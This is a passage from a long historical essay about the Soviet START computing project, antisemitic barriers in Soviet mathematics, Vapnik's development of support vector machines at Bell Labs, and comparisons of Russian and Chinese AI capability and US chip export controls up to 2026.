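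START's organisers chose a new legal form, the temporary collective, which let people from different institutes work together for three years and then disband. The proposal needed 121 signatures, about twice as many as a factory manager had to collect to produce a flat iron. START began on 1 April 1985, two years after the first discussions. It had more than 200 people in five cities and a budget of about five million rubles a year. Participants were each promised a bonus of roughly ten months' pay if they met their goals on time.

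START met its goals. By April 1988 it had prototypes of the 32-bit Kronos processor, a parallel computer built from several Kronos processors, and the MARS-M, a parallel machine for scientific calculations. START's deputy director said the work would normally have taken at least five years. But Wolcott points out that the MARS-M team had already been working for five years when START began, so the three-year figure is misleading.

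The AI part of START consisted mostly of software. *Three new-generation software environments* describes its central technique, which came from Estonia and let a computer write programs by logical proof. Suppose a user enters three rules:

1. Speed and time give distance.
2. Distance and fuel consumption give the amount of fuel.
3. The amount of fuel and its price give the cost.

If the user asks for the cost of a journey and supplies the speed, time, consumption and price, the computer proves that it can calculate the cost by applying the rules in order. The steps of the proof then become the program. The computer does not learn from examples, so people have to supply every rule.

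### Two factories

START's leaders needed factories to turn their designs into products. They paid the Kristall plant in Kyiv more than a million rubles a year to put the Kronos on a set of chips. Kristall was eager for the work, but after about four years it had only a version with too many errors to use. The plant had already failed to copy an Intel processor, so its engineers or equipment may not have been good enough. Some people told Wolcott that Kristall also had a reason not to finish, because a working chip would have ended a profitable contract.

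The computer factory in Penza, which built the MARS-M prototype, could do the work but had little reason to. A deputy minister ordered it to start in 1982, but by early 1985 it had done almost nothing. Marchuk then asked local party leaders to put pressure on the director, who took offence and stopped the project completely. Work resumed at the end of the year, after Marchuk persuaded the minister himself to give an order. START's engineers travelled to Penza every month for nearly three years to keep it going.

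In 1988 the factory reversed its position and asked the engineers to help it mass-produce the MARS-M. New rules allowed it to profit from making computers, and state orders were falling. This is unusually direct evidence for the institutional explanation, because the factory and the machine were the same and only the incentives and the workload had changed.

Although the MARS-M had a willing factory, only owners of the large Elbrus computers could use it, because it relied on them for input and output. A chemistry institute in Novosibirsk was interested but wanted to run its existing programs, which the unusual design made very difficult. The money ran out in 1990. The Kronos did little better. Customers placed tentative orders for 30 to 50 workstations at 100,000 rubles each, but START's successors sold fewer than ten.

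In *The START Project* (2011), Alexander Marchuk, who led the work on the Kronos, blames the economic and political crisis for industry's failure to use the best results. The crisis cut off funding, but it does not explain why the Penza factory ignored an order from 1982 to 1985, or why Kristall could not make a working chip. According to Krayneva (2023), START helped create the Institute of Informatics Systems in Novosibirsk in 1990. By the middle of 1991, about a quarter of the institute's staff had left.

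### Was the neglect of learning a Soviet failing?

Leading researchers abroad also preferred to represent knowledge as rules and symbols. Japan described its project's goal as "knowledge-based information processing", according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Minsky, who helped to organise the Tbilisi conference, had co-written the book that discouraged American work on the perceptron. The American revival of neural networks came only in 1986 and 1987, while the Academy was setting up its AI council, so Soviet officials could hardly have been expected to foresee it.

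Pushkin and Dmitry Pospelov criticised American logic programs as well as statistics, so Soviet AI was not simply a copy of the Western kind. But their alternative still relied on people to describe the world for the machine. The programme was more distinctive in its purpose, which was to help manage a planned economy. By the time AI had its own council, reformers were turning to markets instead.

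The exclusion probably did little harm to the theory of learning, because Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a laboratory and could publish without Germogen Pospelov's approval. It may have left them with fewer students and fewer contacts with foreign AI researchers. Membership of the AI council would not have given them the computers and industrial users they lacked, because its members did not have enough of either. Even START, which the head of GKNT backed, could not get a working chip from Kyiv.

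## Discrimination against Jewish scientists, and emigration

The shortage of computers and industrial users affected everyone who worked on learning machines at the Institute of Control Sciences, but Aleksandr Lerner and Vladimir Vapnik faced further obstacles because they were Jewish. Soviet internal passports recorded "Jewish" as a nationality, so examiners and degree committees could see it on a form. No published rule required them to treat Jews differently, and the constitution forbade such discrimination.

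### The entrance examination at Moscow State University

The Faculty of Mechanics and Mathematics at Moscow State University trained many of the country's best mathematicians. From about 1970 until the late 1980s, its examiners turned away most Jewish applicants, mainly through the oral examination, where they could ask each applicant different questions.

*Jewish Problems* (Khovanova and Radul, 2011) collects questions that examiners kept for applicants they wanted to fail. One was to determine which is larger, the logarithm of 3 to base 2 or the logarithm of 5 to base 3. The first is larger, which takes two lines to show by comparing both numbers with 1.5. Raising 2 to the power 1.5 gives the square root of 8, which is less than 3, so the first logarithm is above 1.5. Raising 3 to the power 1.5 gives the square root of 27, which is more than 5, so the second is below 1.5. Few 17-year-olds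 would think of this comparison under pressure, but because the solution is so short, examiners could show that the question was elementary if an applicant appealed.

The mathematicians Boris Kanevsky and Valery Senderov compiled the 1979 admissions results in an unofficial study, *Intellectual Genocide*. They included only graduates of Moscow's specialised mathematics schools, so both groups were well prepared. The faculty admitted 40 of the 47 non-Jewish applicants (85 per cent) and 6 of the 40 Jewish applicants (15 per cent). Kanevsky and Senderov opposed the policy and gathered the data themselves, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by chance or slight sampling bias.

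The Moscow oil and gas institute, where Lerner's friend Yakov Khurgin was a professor, admitted many applicants the university had rejected to study applied mathematics. One was Edward Frenkel, who failed the university's examination in 1984 and received an invitation to Harvard five years later. From 1978, mathematicians also taught unofficial classes in Moscow for rejected students.

These barriers came too late to affect the founders of Soviet learning theory, who had finished their studies by the early 1960s, but they did affect the generation needed to continue their work. The faculty was turning away some of the strongest young mathematicians in Moscow in the decade when Vapnik and Chervonenkis were publishing their main books. It is impossible to say how many of those applicants would have chosen machine learning.

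### Vapnik's thesis

A Soviet scientist could earn a candidate's degree, roughly equivalent to a PhD, and then a higher doctorate, which usually led to a professorship or a laboratory of one's own. A council of specialists heard the thesis defence, and then VAK, the state certifying commission, decided whether to confirm the degree. VAK could send the thesis to another reviewer, whom scientists called a "black opponent". The reviewer's name and arguments were often kept secret from the author, who could then hardly answer the criticism.

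In an afterword to the 2006 edition of *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*, Vapnik wrote that VAK imposed a hostile reviewer on his doctoral thesis, and that he withdrew it and then published the work as a book in 1979. This is his own account, written more than 25 years later, but the public record is consistent with it. *Vladimir N. Vapnik*, the Institute of Control Sciences' page on his career, lists a 448-page book from the Academy's publishing house in 1979, and he did not receive the higher doctorate until 1984.

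The reason for the reviewer's hostility is harder to prove. Boris Gnedenko had already dismissed the same theory as not being statistics, so a reviewer could have opposed it for professional reasons. Because the review was secret, no one could tell prejudice from an honest objection, which is a fault in the procedure whatever the reviewer's motive.

VAK could deny Vapnik a degree, but it did not stop him from working or publishing. In 1982 Springer published an English translation of the book, which later mattered more than the degree. In 1984 he and four colleagues, including Chervonenkis, published an 816-page volume of algorithms and programs.

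### Lerner's 17 years

Lerner had much more to lose than Vapnik. He was a founder of the theory of optimal control, which finds the fastest or most efficient way to bring a system to a desired state, and he headed the institute's department of large-scale systems. In 1971, in his late fifties, he applied to emigrate to Israel. The authorities refused, and he became one of the best-known refuseniks, Soviet citizens whom the state would not allow to leave.

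Refuseniks lost contact with colleagues who wanted to stay on good terms with the government. Lerner organised and led a scientific seminar so they could keep discussing research, according to the Institute of Control Sciences' *Alexander Ya. Lerner*. He also began to design an artificial heart. In January 1988, when he was 74, the authorities let him emigrate, and he became a professor at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. There he learned that no existing material was suitable for his pump, which he might have found out years earlier in a laboratory with the right specialists.

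The institute's list of his publications gives some idea of how the refusal affected his work. It shows 14 papers in the institute's journal, *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika*, between 1950 and 1970, and none after that. The same page probably misdates his work with a colleague, Burkov, on fair rules for managing organisations. It places the work in the late 1970s, which would mean that he had gone on working with the institute, but their book on the subject came out in 1971.

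Lerner's application to emigrate also broke up the laboratory where the theory of learning had begun. Vapnik and Chervonenkis moved to Petrovskii's laboratory the same year. They continued to develop the theory, publishing their main book in 1974 and proving a more general version of their convergence theorem in 1981. The Soviet Union lost most of Lerner's scientific work 17 years before he left the country, so his case is more an example of discrimination than of emigration.

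### How two Moscow methods met in New Jersey

Vapnik left Moscow in 1990 and joined Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. He shared an office with Isabelle Guyon, a French physicist. Almost everyone at the lab was then working on multilayer neural networks, and Guyon recalls heated discussions in which Vapnik argued for his own older method, the optimal separating hyperplane, which uses a flat boundary.

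Guyon's husband, Bernhard Boser, was building special hardware for neural networks. He decided to spend the last three months before the couple moved to Berkeley programming Vapnik's method. According to Bottou in *Support Vector Machine Software*, Boser based his first version on ideas in Vapnik's 1982 book. Through this book, the English translation of the work Vapnik had withdrawn from VAK, his ideas came to be programmed in the United States.

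The flat boundary did well at first, and Vapnik suggested curving it by adding products of the inputs. Guyon, who had tested Aizerman's potential functions in Paris, proposed using a kernel instead. Vapnik initially resisted because the kernel method's inventors had belonged to a competing team at his old institute. Boser tried the kernel anyway, and it worked. *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) presented the result, the support vector machine.

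To classify a new input x, the machine computes

total = b + the sum of α × y × K(example, x) over all training examples

Here y is 1 or −1 depending on the example's class, K is the kernel, α is the strength of the example's influence, and b is a constant. The sign of the total gives the class. Aizerman's machine used a sum of the same form, but its training stopped once the boundary made no mistakes. The support vector machine uses the strengths that leave the widest gap between the classes. Most of these strengths are zero, and the examples with strengths above zero are the support vectors.

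The two-switch problem shows how this works. We represent "on" as 1 and "off" as −1, and the positive class contains the cases where exactly one switch is on. The kernel adds 1 to the scalar product of two examples and squares the result.

1. Comparing an example with itself gives (2 + 1)² = 9. Comparing it with any of the other three gives 1, because the scalar product is either 0 or −2.
2. The best strengths are the ones that maximise the sum of all the α's minus half the sum of α × α′ × y × y′ × K over all pairs of examples, counting each pair in both orders and each example with itself.
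3. By symmetry all four strengths are equal. The quantity to maximise is then 4α − 16α², which is largest when α = 1/8.
4. With these strengths and b = 0, the total simplifies to −(first switch × second switch).

The total is 1 when the switches differ and −1 when they match, so the machine gets all four cases right. No one specified that it should multiply the inputs. The kernel made products available, and the search for the widest gap selected the one that mattered.

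For images, a kernel greatly reduces the number of values the computer has to find. An image of 16 by 16 dots has 256 numbers, and Guyon, Boser and Vapnik estimate in *Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-Dimension Classifiers* that a boundary using products of up to four of them has about four billion weights. With a kernel, the computer has to find only one strength for each training example.

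A machine with billions of weights can learn from far fewer examples than it has weights. Chervonenkis's argument of June 1966 still applies to such a machine, so its expected error depends on the share of examples that are support vectors, not on the number of weights. In *Support-Vector Networks* (1995), Cortes and Vapnik trained ten such machines, one for each digit, on 7,300 images. With products of up to four inputs, each machine used an average of 165 support vectors, or about 2.3 per cent of the examples. In their tests, no single machine's error exceeded 1.5 per cent.

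### What Bell Labs supplied

The images were handwritten digits that the US Postal Service had recorded from real mail. The researchers had thousands of examples of a task that a customer wanted done, and 2,000 more for testing. Guyon and colleagues reported an error rate of 4.9 per cent on the test digits, against 5.1 per cent for a multilayer network that Yann LeCun's team at Bell Labs had designed for the task. The difference was four mistakes, practically a tie, but the new method had none of the knowledge of images that LeCun's team had built into their network.

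Cortes and Vapnik improved the method by letting it misclassify a few training examples at a price, since real data contain smudges and wrong labels. They compared it with others on the same postal digits:

| Method | Errors on the test digits |
|---|---|
| People | 2.5% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 4.2–4.7% |
| LeCun's five-layer network | 5.1% |
| Best two-layer network | 6.6% |
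| Support vector machine, flat boundary | 12.0% |
| Decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions | 16–17% |

They centred, straightened and smoothed the images before giving them to the support vector machine, which may explain part of its lead. On a larger set, with 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, it misclassified 1.1 per cent of the test digits without any preparation.

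The equipment was ordinary by American standards. A workstation computed one boundary for the postal digits in less than five minutes, using an optimisation routine that Boser and colleagues took from a public program library. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had once worked out the comparisons between pairs of images by hand, but the postal digits required about 26.6 million of them. Computers of the early 1990s had trouble with that many at once, so Boser used a technique from Vapnik's book. It trains the machine on one portion of the data, keeps the support vectors, adds the examples from the next portion that the machine handles badly, and repeats.

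Colleagues at Bell Labs mattered at least as much. Guyon knew about kernels, Boser could program quickly, and LeCun's team was a strong competitor. Bell Labs had rival groups, as the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow had in the 1960s. The Moscow groups had mostly argued about theorems, but those at Bell Labs tested their methods on the same handwritten digits, so anyone could see which method made fewer mistakes.

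Guyon's story also suggests that the Moscow rivalry did more harm than the dates alone indicate. If Vapnik was still reluctant to use Aizerman's idea in 1991, in another country, he was probably reluctant in 1965 too. However, Guyon posted this recollection on Facebook about 25 years after the event, and Vapnik's resistance did not last long.

Emigration seems to have supplied a persistent advocate more than secret knowledge. Americans such as Thomas Cover had also studied boundaries with wide gaps between classes from the 1960s, according to the University of Bristol's *Further Reading*, notes to a textbook on the subject. Aizerman's kernels had reached Guyon in Paris without any of their inventors emigrating. Vapnik's book had been in English for nine years, but nobody at Bell Labs programmed the method until he was working alongside them and arguing for it.

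The institute in Moscow had used its methods on cancer diagnosis and gold ore, work that Vapnik's *An overview of statistical learning theory* (1999) understates when it describes the theory as purely theoretical until the 1990s. Vapnik told the BBVA Foundation, which gave him, Guyon and Bernhard Schölkopf a prize, that his work began with a small practical problem, telling oil from water in geological surveys (BBVA Foundation's *Isabelle Guyon*). The scale of use grew in New Jersey, as other people could now run the method on their own data. Scientists went on to use it in genomics, medical imaging and the search for planets around other stars.

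### Mathematicians who left after 1991

Vapnik's career is famous because it went well, so it is weak evidence about emigration in general. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied Soviet mathematicians as a whole. By their count, more than 1,000 of them, nearly a tenth of the total, moved abroad after the Soviet Union collapsed. About a third of those emigrants went to the United States.

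Soviet and American mathematicians had long worked in partial isolation and specialised in different fields. Soviet mathematicians were strong in differential equations, for example, while many Americans worked in statistics. Any effect of the Soviet immigrants should therefore have been greatest on Americans whose fields overlapped with theirs. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran compared the publications of these Americans with those of other Americans, before and after 1992.

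American mathematicians in overlapping fields published less after the Soviet mathematicians arrived, and more of them moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up the loss, so the total output of American mathematics did not grow much, probably because the number of university posts and journal pages hardly changed. Talented immigrants do not automatically increase a country's output, and in this respect Bell Labs in 1990 was a better place for them to arrive than a mathematics department in 1992.

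The effect of emigration on those who stayed behind is more relevant to the Soviet case. *Which Peers Matter?* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) distinguishes between losing co-authors, colleagues at the same institution, and others in the same field. It found clear harm only to mathematicians who lost very productive co-authors. Losing other colleagues had no such effect, perhaps because it also left more posts and money for those who remained.

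Chervonenkis lost this kind of partner. He stayed at the institute for the rest of his life and did original work, including a theorem on when learning fails. Gammerman and Vovk report that in his later research on genetic data he independently invented kernels for comparing strings of letters, well after Western researchers had published them. They attribute this to his temperament, because he preferred inventing things to reading about them, although it looks like the result of isolation. He lost his co-author in the same years that Soviet research lost its funding, so his case alone is not enough to separate the effects of the two losses.

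### Grants that kept scientists in research

Many more scientists gave up research without leaving the country. Inflation destroyed the value of their salaries, and business or ordinary jobs paid better. In 1993 the International Science Foundation, which the financier George Soros had set up, gave $500 each to more than 28,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. To qualify, a scientist needed three articles in leading journals from the previous five years.

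This rule created a natural experiment, which the economist Ina Ganguli analysed in *Saving Soviet Science* (2017). Scientists with two qualifying articles were probably much like those with three, but only those with three got the grant, so any sharp difference in their later careers was most likely due to the money. Ganguli found that the grant more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff and made them more likely to stay in science, and that the effect lasted for years.

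The result applies best to scientists close to the cutoff, and it concerns papers, which are much cheaper to produce than computers. But it shows that keeping many researchers at work would have cost little, since paying $500 to 28,000 people comes to $14 million. For scientists near the cutoff, the collapse of funding was a direct cause of lost research even when they didn't emigrate.

### Did emigration cause the failure?

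Most Jewish emigration came too late to have caused the Soviet lag in computing. The Soviet Union was already far behind when its ministers decided in 1969 to copy IBM's computers, and large-scale emigration began only in 1971. It reached about 51,000 people in 1979, fell below 1,000 in 1984, and became a mass departure only at the end of the 1980s.

Emigration could still have helped to end a field that might otherwise have recovered. Vapnik's group was still scientifically active when he left. He had published a paper with a colleague in the institute's journal in 1989, and the gold mine had been using Chervonenkis's system since 1986. His departure removed the person most determined to turn the theory into a general tool, just as computers were becoming fast enough for it.

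If he had stayed, however, he would have had no data set of handwritten postal digits, few modern workstations and, within two years, hardly any salary. It is hard to see who in Moscow would have funded work on the support vector machine in 1992, when even START had run out of money. His departure mattered so much partly because the country had so few younger specialists, a shortage that the entrance examiners at Moscow State University had helped to maintain.

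Discrimination is therefore more likely than emigration to have been a cause, because it began earlier and did damage while the scientists were still in the country. It cannot explain the shortage of chips or the quarrels between ministries, which would have held back any researcher. But it wasted the talent of people in the one part of the field where the Soviet Union was ahead. Closing the border did not prevent this. The state kept Lerner in Moscow until 1988, but his institute's journal published nothing more by him.

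## Talent and capability in Russia, China, Canada and Britain since 1991

Frontier AI now consists mainly of large language models, programs that learn from vast numbers of examples to predict text and can answer questions, write software and work through long tasks. Engineers train them with backpropagation and a version of the gradient procedure that Tsypkin studied in Moscow in the 1960s. Any good university teaches these methods, so a country's advantage now comes from computing power instead. A leading model requires many thousands of specialised chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia.

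American companies make the strongest models, but Russia, China, Canada and Britain have all produced excellent researchers since 1991. These four countries have had very different governments, so their records help test the explanations for the Soviet failure.

### What Russia had by 2022

Yandex, which launched its search engine in 1997, had millions of users and a reason to keep improving its programs, both of which the Institute of Control Sciences had lacked. It was a private company and competed directly with Google for Russian searches. It also trained a new generation at its School of Data Analysis, which opened in 2007 and where Alexey Chervonenkis taught.

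In 2021 Yandex switched on three supercomputers, named after Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov. The Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world that November. In June 2022 the company published YaLM, a language model with 100 billion parameters, after training it for 65 days on 800 Nvidia chips. Yandex was behind the frontier, since OpenAI had finished a larger model, GPT-3, two years earlier, but it had a lasting capability made up of working systems, trained staff, demanding users and hardware it could buy.

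Yandex's success supports the institutional explanation for the Soviet failure. Russia was still much poorer than the United States, yet Yandex, a company with competitors and customers, did what the Soviet ministries had not done. In 2009 the state bank Sberbank, now called Sber, acquired a "golden share" that let it veto the sale of a large stake in Yandex, and a later law pushed Yandex to show news only from registered outlets. Neither form of state interference stopped the engineers from working.

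### The break-up of Yandex

The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did Yandex far more damage. Nasdaq suspended trading in its shares, and in June the European Union sanctioned its co-founder, Arkady Volozh, who resigned as chief executive. In July 2024 the Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russian investors for about $5.4 billion. The whole company had been worth more than $30 billion in late 2021, but Russian rules required foreign sellers to sell for no more than half the market price.

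The parent company kept about 1,300 employees outside Russia, renamed itself Nebius and began renting out computing power for AI. In September 2025 it signed a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion, about three times what the Russian business had sold for. Part of Russia's best AI engineering team had become valuable abroad, as Vapnik had at Bell Labs, but this time a whole company had moved, with its managers and working methods.

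### How many people left

Nobody has an exact count of departures from Russia since 2022. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the staff of IT companies, had left and not returned. He added that four-fifths of them still worked for Russian employers. Both figures come from a government with an interest in making the loss look small.

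Johannes Wachs found a similar share using a different method in *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (2023). He recorded the locations of very active programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub a year before the war and again in November 2022. Of those who had been in Russia, 11.1 per cent now listed another country, against 2.8 per cent in comparable countries nearby. A further 13.2 per cent had hidden their location, so the true share may be higher. Those who left had been more active and better connected than those who stayed.

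The news site The Bell estimated that at least 650,000 emigrants in total were still abroad in mid-2024. Novaya Gazeta Europe counted at least 2,500 scientists who had left by early 2024, using the career histories that researchers post in an international register. This count is surely too low, since many scientists do not update their entries.

A tenth of Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1991, and the proportion of programmers who left more recently is close to that. The mathematicians mostly left because the state had stopped paying them. Most of the programmers had good jobs, so their departure is easier to trace to what the government did.

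### Chips for Russian models

The United States and its allies cut off exports of advanced chips to Russia within days of the invasion. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's best chips, also stopped producing the Elbrus processors designed by successors to Lebedev's institute. According to a Chinese commentary on the business site Huxiu (2026), Russian factories can mass-produce chips at 90 to 180 nanometres. These figures are rough labels for chip generations, and smaller is better. Intel introduced its 90-nanometre chips in 2004.

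Russia's largest AI computers therefore date from before the war. The same commentary, as Phoenix published it (2026), lists the three Yandex machines and two at Sber, all with Nvidia processors, and notes that the Chervonenkis has dropped out of the world's top hundred. Sber has also had access to some newer chips. In an entry on MERA, a Russian set of tests for language models, its team lists 32 Nvidia H100s, which began shipping only after the restrictions started. It is unclear from the entry whether the chips were in Russia or rented abroad. Thirty-two are enough to run a large model but far too few to train one.

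Herman Gref, the head of Sber, told a company conference in September 2026 that the winners in AI are those who can run many experiments in parallel, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva. If an experiment takes 100 chips for a week, a laboratory with 1,000 chips can try ten ideas a week, while one with 100,000 can try a thousand. To keep up, the smaller laboratory needs a far larger share of its ideas to succeed, even if its researchers are better.

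### Where Russian models stand

Sber's managers give different accounts of the gap. Gref put the gap with Chinese models at about six months and feared it would last. In October Anton Frolov, who runs the bank's generative AI division, told the state news service Vesti that Russia was about six months behind China and perhaps 12 months behind the best American models, mainly for lack of chips. Three weeks later a regional head of the bank claimed in the online newspaper Vek (2026) that Sber's model, GigaChat, was only a month behind the latest version of China's DeepSeek. Vedomosti reported in September that a deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, had said Russian models lead in some areas.

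Gref and Frolov are more believable because they were admitting a weakness, although pointing to chips also spares their own staff from blame. According to BFM.ru, the director of AI development at their competitor Yandex agrees and expects unequal access to computing power to leave Russia further behind.

There is little independent evidence, and it is older than Sber's present estimate. In January 2025 The Moscow Times (2025) compared Sber's new model with one OpenAI had released about two years earlier, and found that Russian models lagged even in Russian. That June the newsletter Import AI (2025) reviewed test results from the GigaChat developers' own paper, in which their largest model came sixth. It concluded that Russia would not compete at the frontier and would struggle even with small open models. If Sber's estimate is right, the lag has shrunk since then, but AI now advances much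 more in a year than it did when Yandex was two years behind GPT-3.

Russian AI products do well at home. VerKo (2026), on the technology site iXBT, reported that Yandex's Alice and Sber's GigaChat had overtaken ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini among Russians. Yandex's browser, which includes Alice, had 71 million monthly users in 2026. CNews (2026) found that the revenue of the 15 largest Russian AI firms had nearly doubled in a year. In July Sber released its flagship, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, free to developers and ordinary users (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*). Sanctions helped these products by driving Western ones out of the market.

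Russian businesses are less loyal to domestic models. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reports that customers of MTS, a large cloud company, used 400 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. On Yandex's own platform, two Chinese models and one American family accounted for 42 per cent of use. Russia has systems in regular use and people who can build them, but its companies increasingly rely on imported models, much as Soviet engineers relied on IBM's designs.

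### How far China is behind

The best Chinese models are open-weight, which means their developers publish the trained weights and anyone with enough computers can run and modify them. The leading American companies keep theirs private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open model trails by finding when a private model first reached the same score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

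The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a wider gap in the spring. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The statisticians choose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then convert the abilities to a scale on which each extra 200 points triples a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

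By DeepSeek's own figures, the lag was only two months. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included tests that no developer could have seen. On one of these unseen tests, in which a model must rewrite programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek 44.

| Source of estimate | Reported in 2026 | Chinese models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
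| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, hacking tasks | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Open-weight models in general | 4 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The British figures come from Import AI (2026), which adds that the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Mozilla's come from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Because the methods differ, the shorter lags further down the table do not prove that China is catching up at that speed. VnExpress (2026) reported in November that newer tests put Chinese open models further behind than earlier estimates had. American companies may also have stronger models they have not released.

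China is months behind by any of these measures, whereas the CIA estimated that Soviet copies of IBM's computers were seven or eight years behind the originals.

### How China differs from the Soviet Union

China is a one-party state that censors its models. Rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek, published by NIST, listed censorship among the risks for users. These rules restrict political content in a model's output but not the mathematics behind it. Soviet computer designers worked under a similar arrangement in the early 1950s.

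Chinese AI companies compete with one another. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model and noted that a growing number of Chinese firms were working at the country's frontier. The following spring it ranked DeepSeek V4 first, and by December Moonshot led the open models again. A Chinese laboratory that falls behind can lose its users within weeks. This threat is the "invisible foot" that Berliner found missing in Soviet industry.

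Chinese AI companies also sell abroad, so they have to satisfy foreign customers, which Soviet computer makers seldom had to do. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat the leading American models in one test of web programming and cost 40 per cent less than Anthropic's previous flagship. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, but that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich.

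China trains most of its own researchers, and some of those who leave come back. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, returned after earning his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied the careers of about 200 researchers who had written DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time in the United States, and most of those had returned to China.

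MacroPolo, an American research group, tracked the researchers who wrote the best papers at the leading machine learning conference. The share who took their first degree in China rose from 29 per cent in 2019 to 47 per cent in 2022, while the share working there rose from 11 to 28 per cent. But many Chinese researchers still leave for good. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese scientists who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still in the United States in 2025. China can absorb this loss because it trains so many people. The Soviet Union lost fewer people before the late 1980s, but it also kept talented applicants out of its best mathematics faculty.

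Open publication may matter most. DeepSeek, Moonshot and their rivals describe their methods in detail, so a good idea at one company reaches the others quickly. Chinese engineers can also download competitors' models, whereas secrecy often kept Soviet engineers from learning about one another's computers.

China's AI industry shows some signs of Soviet habits. In March 2025 The Information, an American technology site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. American companies also accuse Chinese ones of training models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fake accounts to do this. If distillation explains much of China's progress, Chinese models will stay behind American ones, just as Soviet copies of the System/360 had to follow IBM.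 But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Russian developers can learn from the same published models and, by Sber's own account, are still well behind.

### The state as a customer for facial recognition

Soviet learning theory had few industrial users, while the Chinese police became very large users of machine learning. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied the consequences in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They matched 9,267 reports of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts by place and date.

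Local authorities bought more facial recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their district. To test whether the purchases worked, the economists used the weather, which affects how much people protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology than elsewhere. The economists could not measure the effect on protest directly, so this part of the evidence is suggestive.

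The suppliers also benefited, releasing about 49 per cent more software products in the two years after winning such a contract than they had before, including programs for commercial customers. Firms might win contracts because they are already growing, which would exaggerate the effect. A companion paper by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), helps with this problem by comparing contracts that gave firms access to different amounts of data. Firms that worked for police forces with many cameras later produced more commercial software than firms that worked for forces with few.

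The difference suggests that data was the cause. A firm that trains a program on police video can reuse what it learns in a product for shops or banks. Soviet ministries were unlikely to give researchers comparable data. The study therefore shows that an authoritarian government's efforts to control people helped innovation, contrary to the common belief that repression hinders it. But the study is about cameras, and language models are trained mostly on text that anyone can collect, so police contracts do little to explain DeepSeek or Moonshot.

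### American chip controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the controls as growing "in fits and starts". In December 2025, for example, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, a chip that earlier rules had blocked.

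Chinese companies adapted to the export controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the first version of the rules, and finished in less than two months. Huawei designs AI chips that a Chinese factory can make, although they are less advanced than Nvidia's. The German broadcaster DW (2026) says the controls also pushed Chinese firms towards cheap open models that run on "good enough" technology.

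Others rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which the rules did not clearly forbid. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Russia or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the limit. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048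 chips would have had almost three times the permitted total, while the 800 older chips on which Yandex trained YaLM would have had a third of it.

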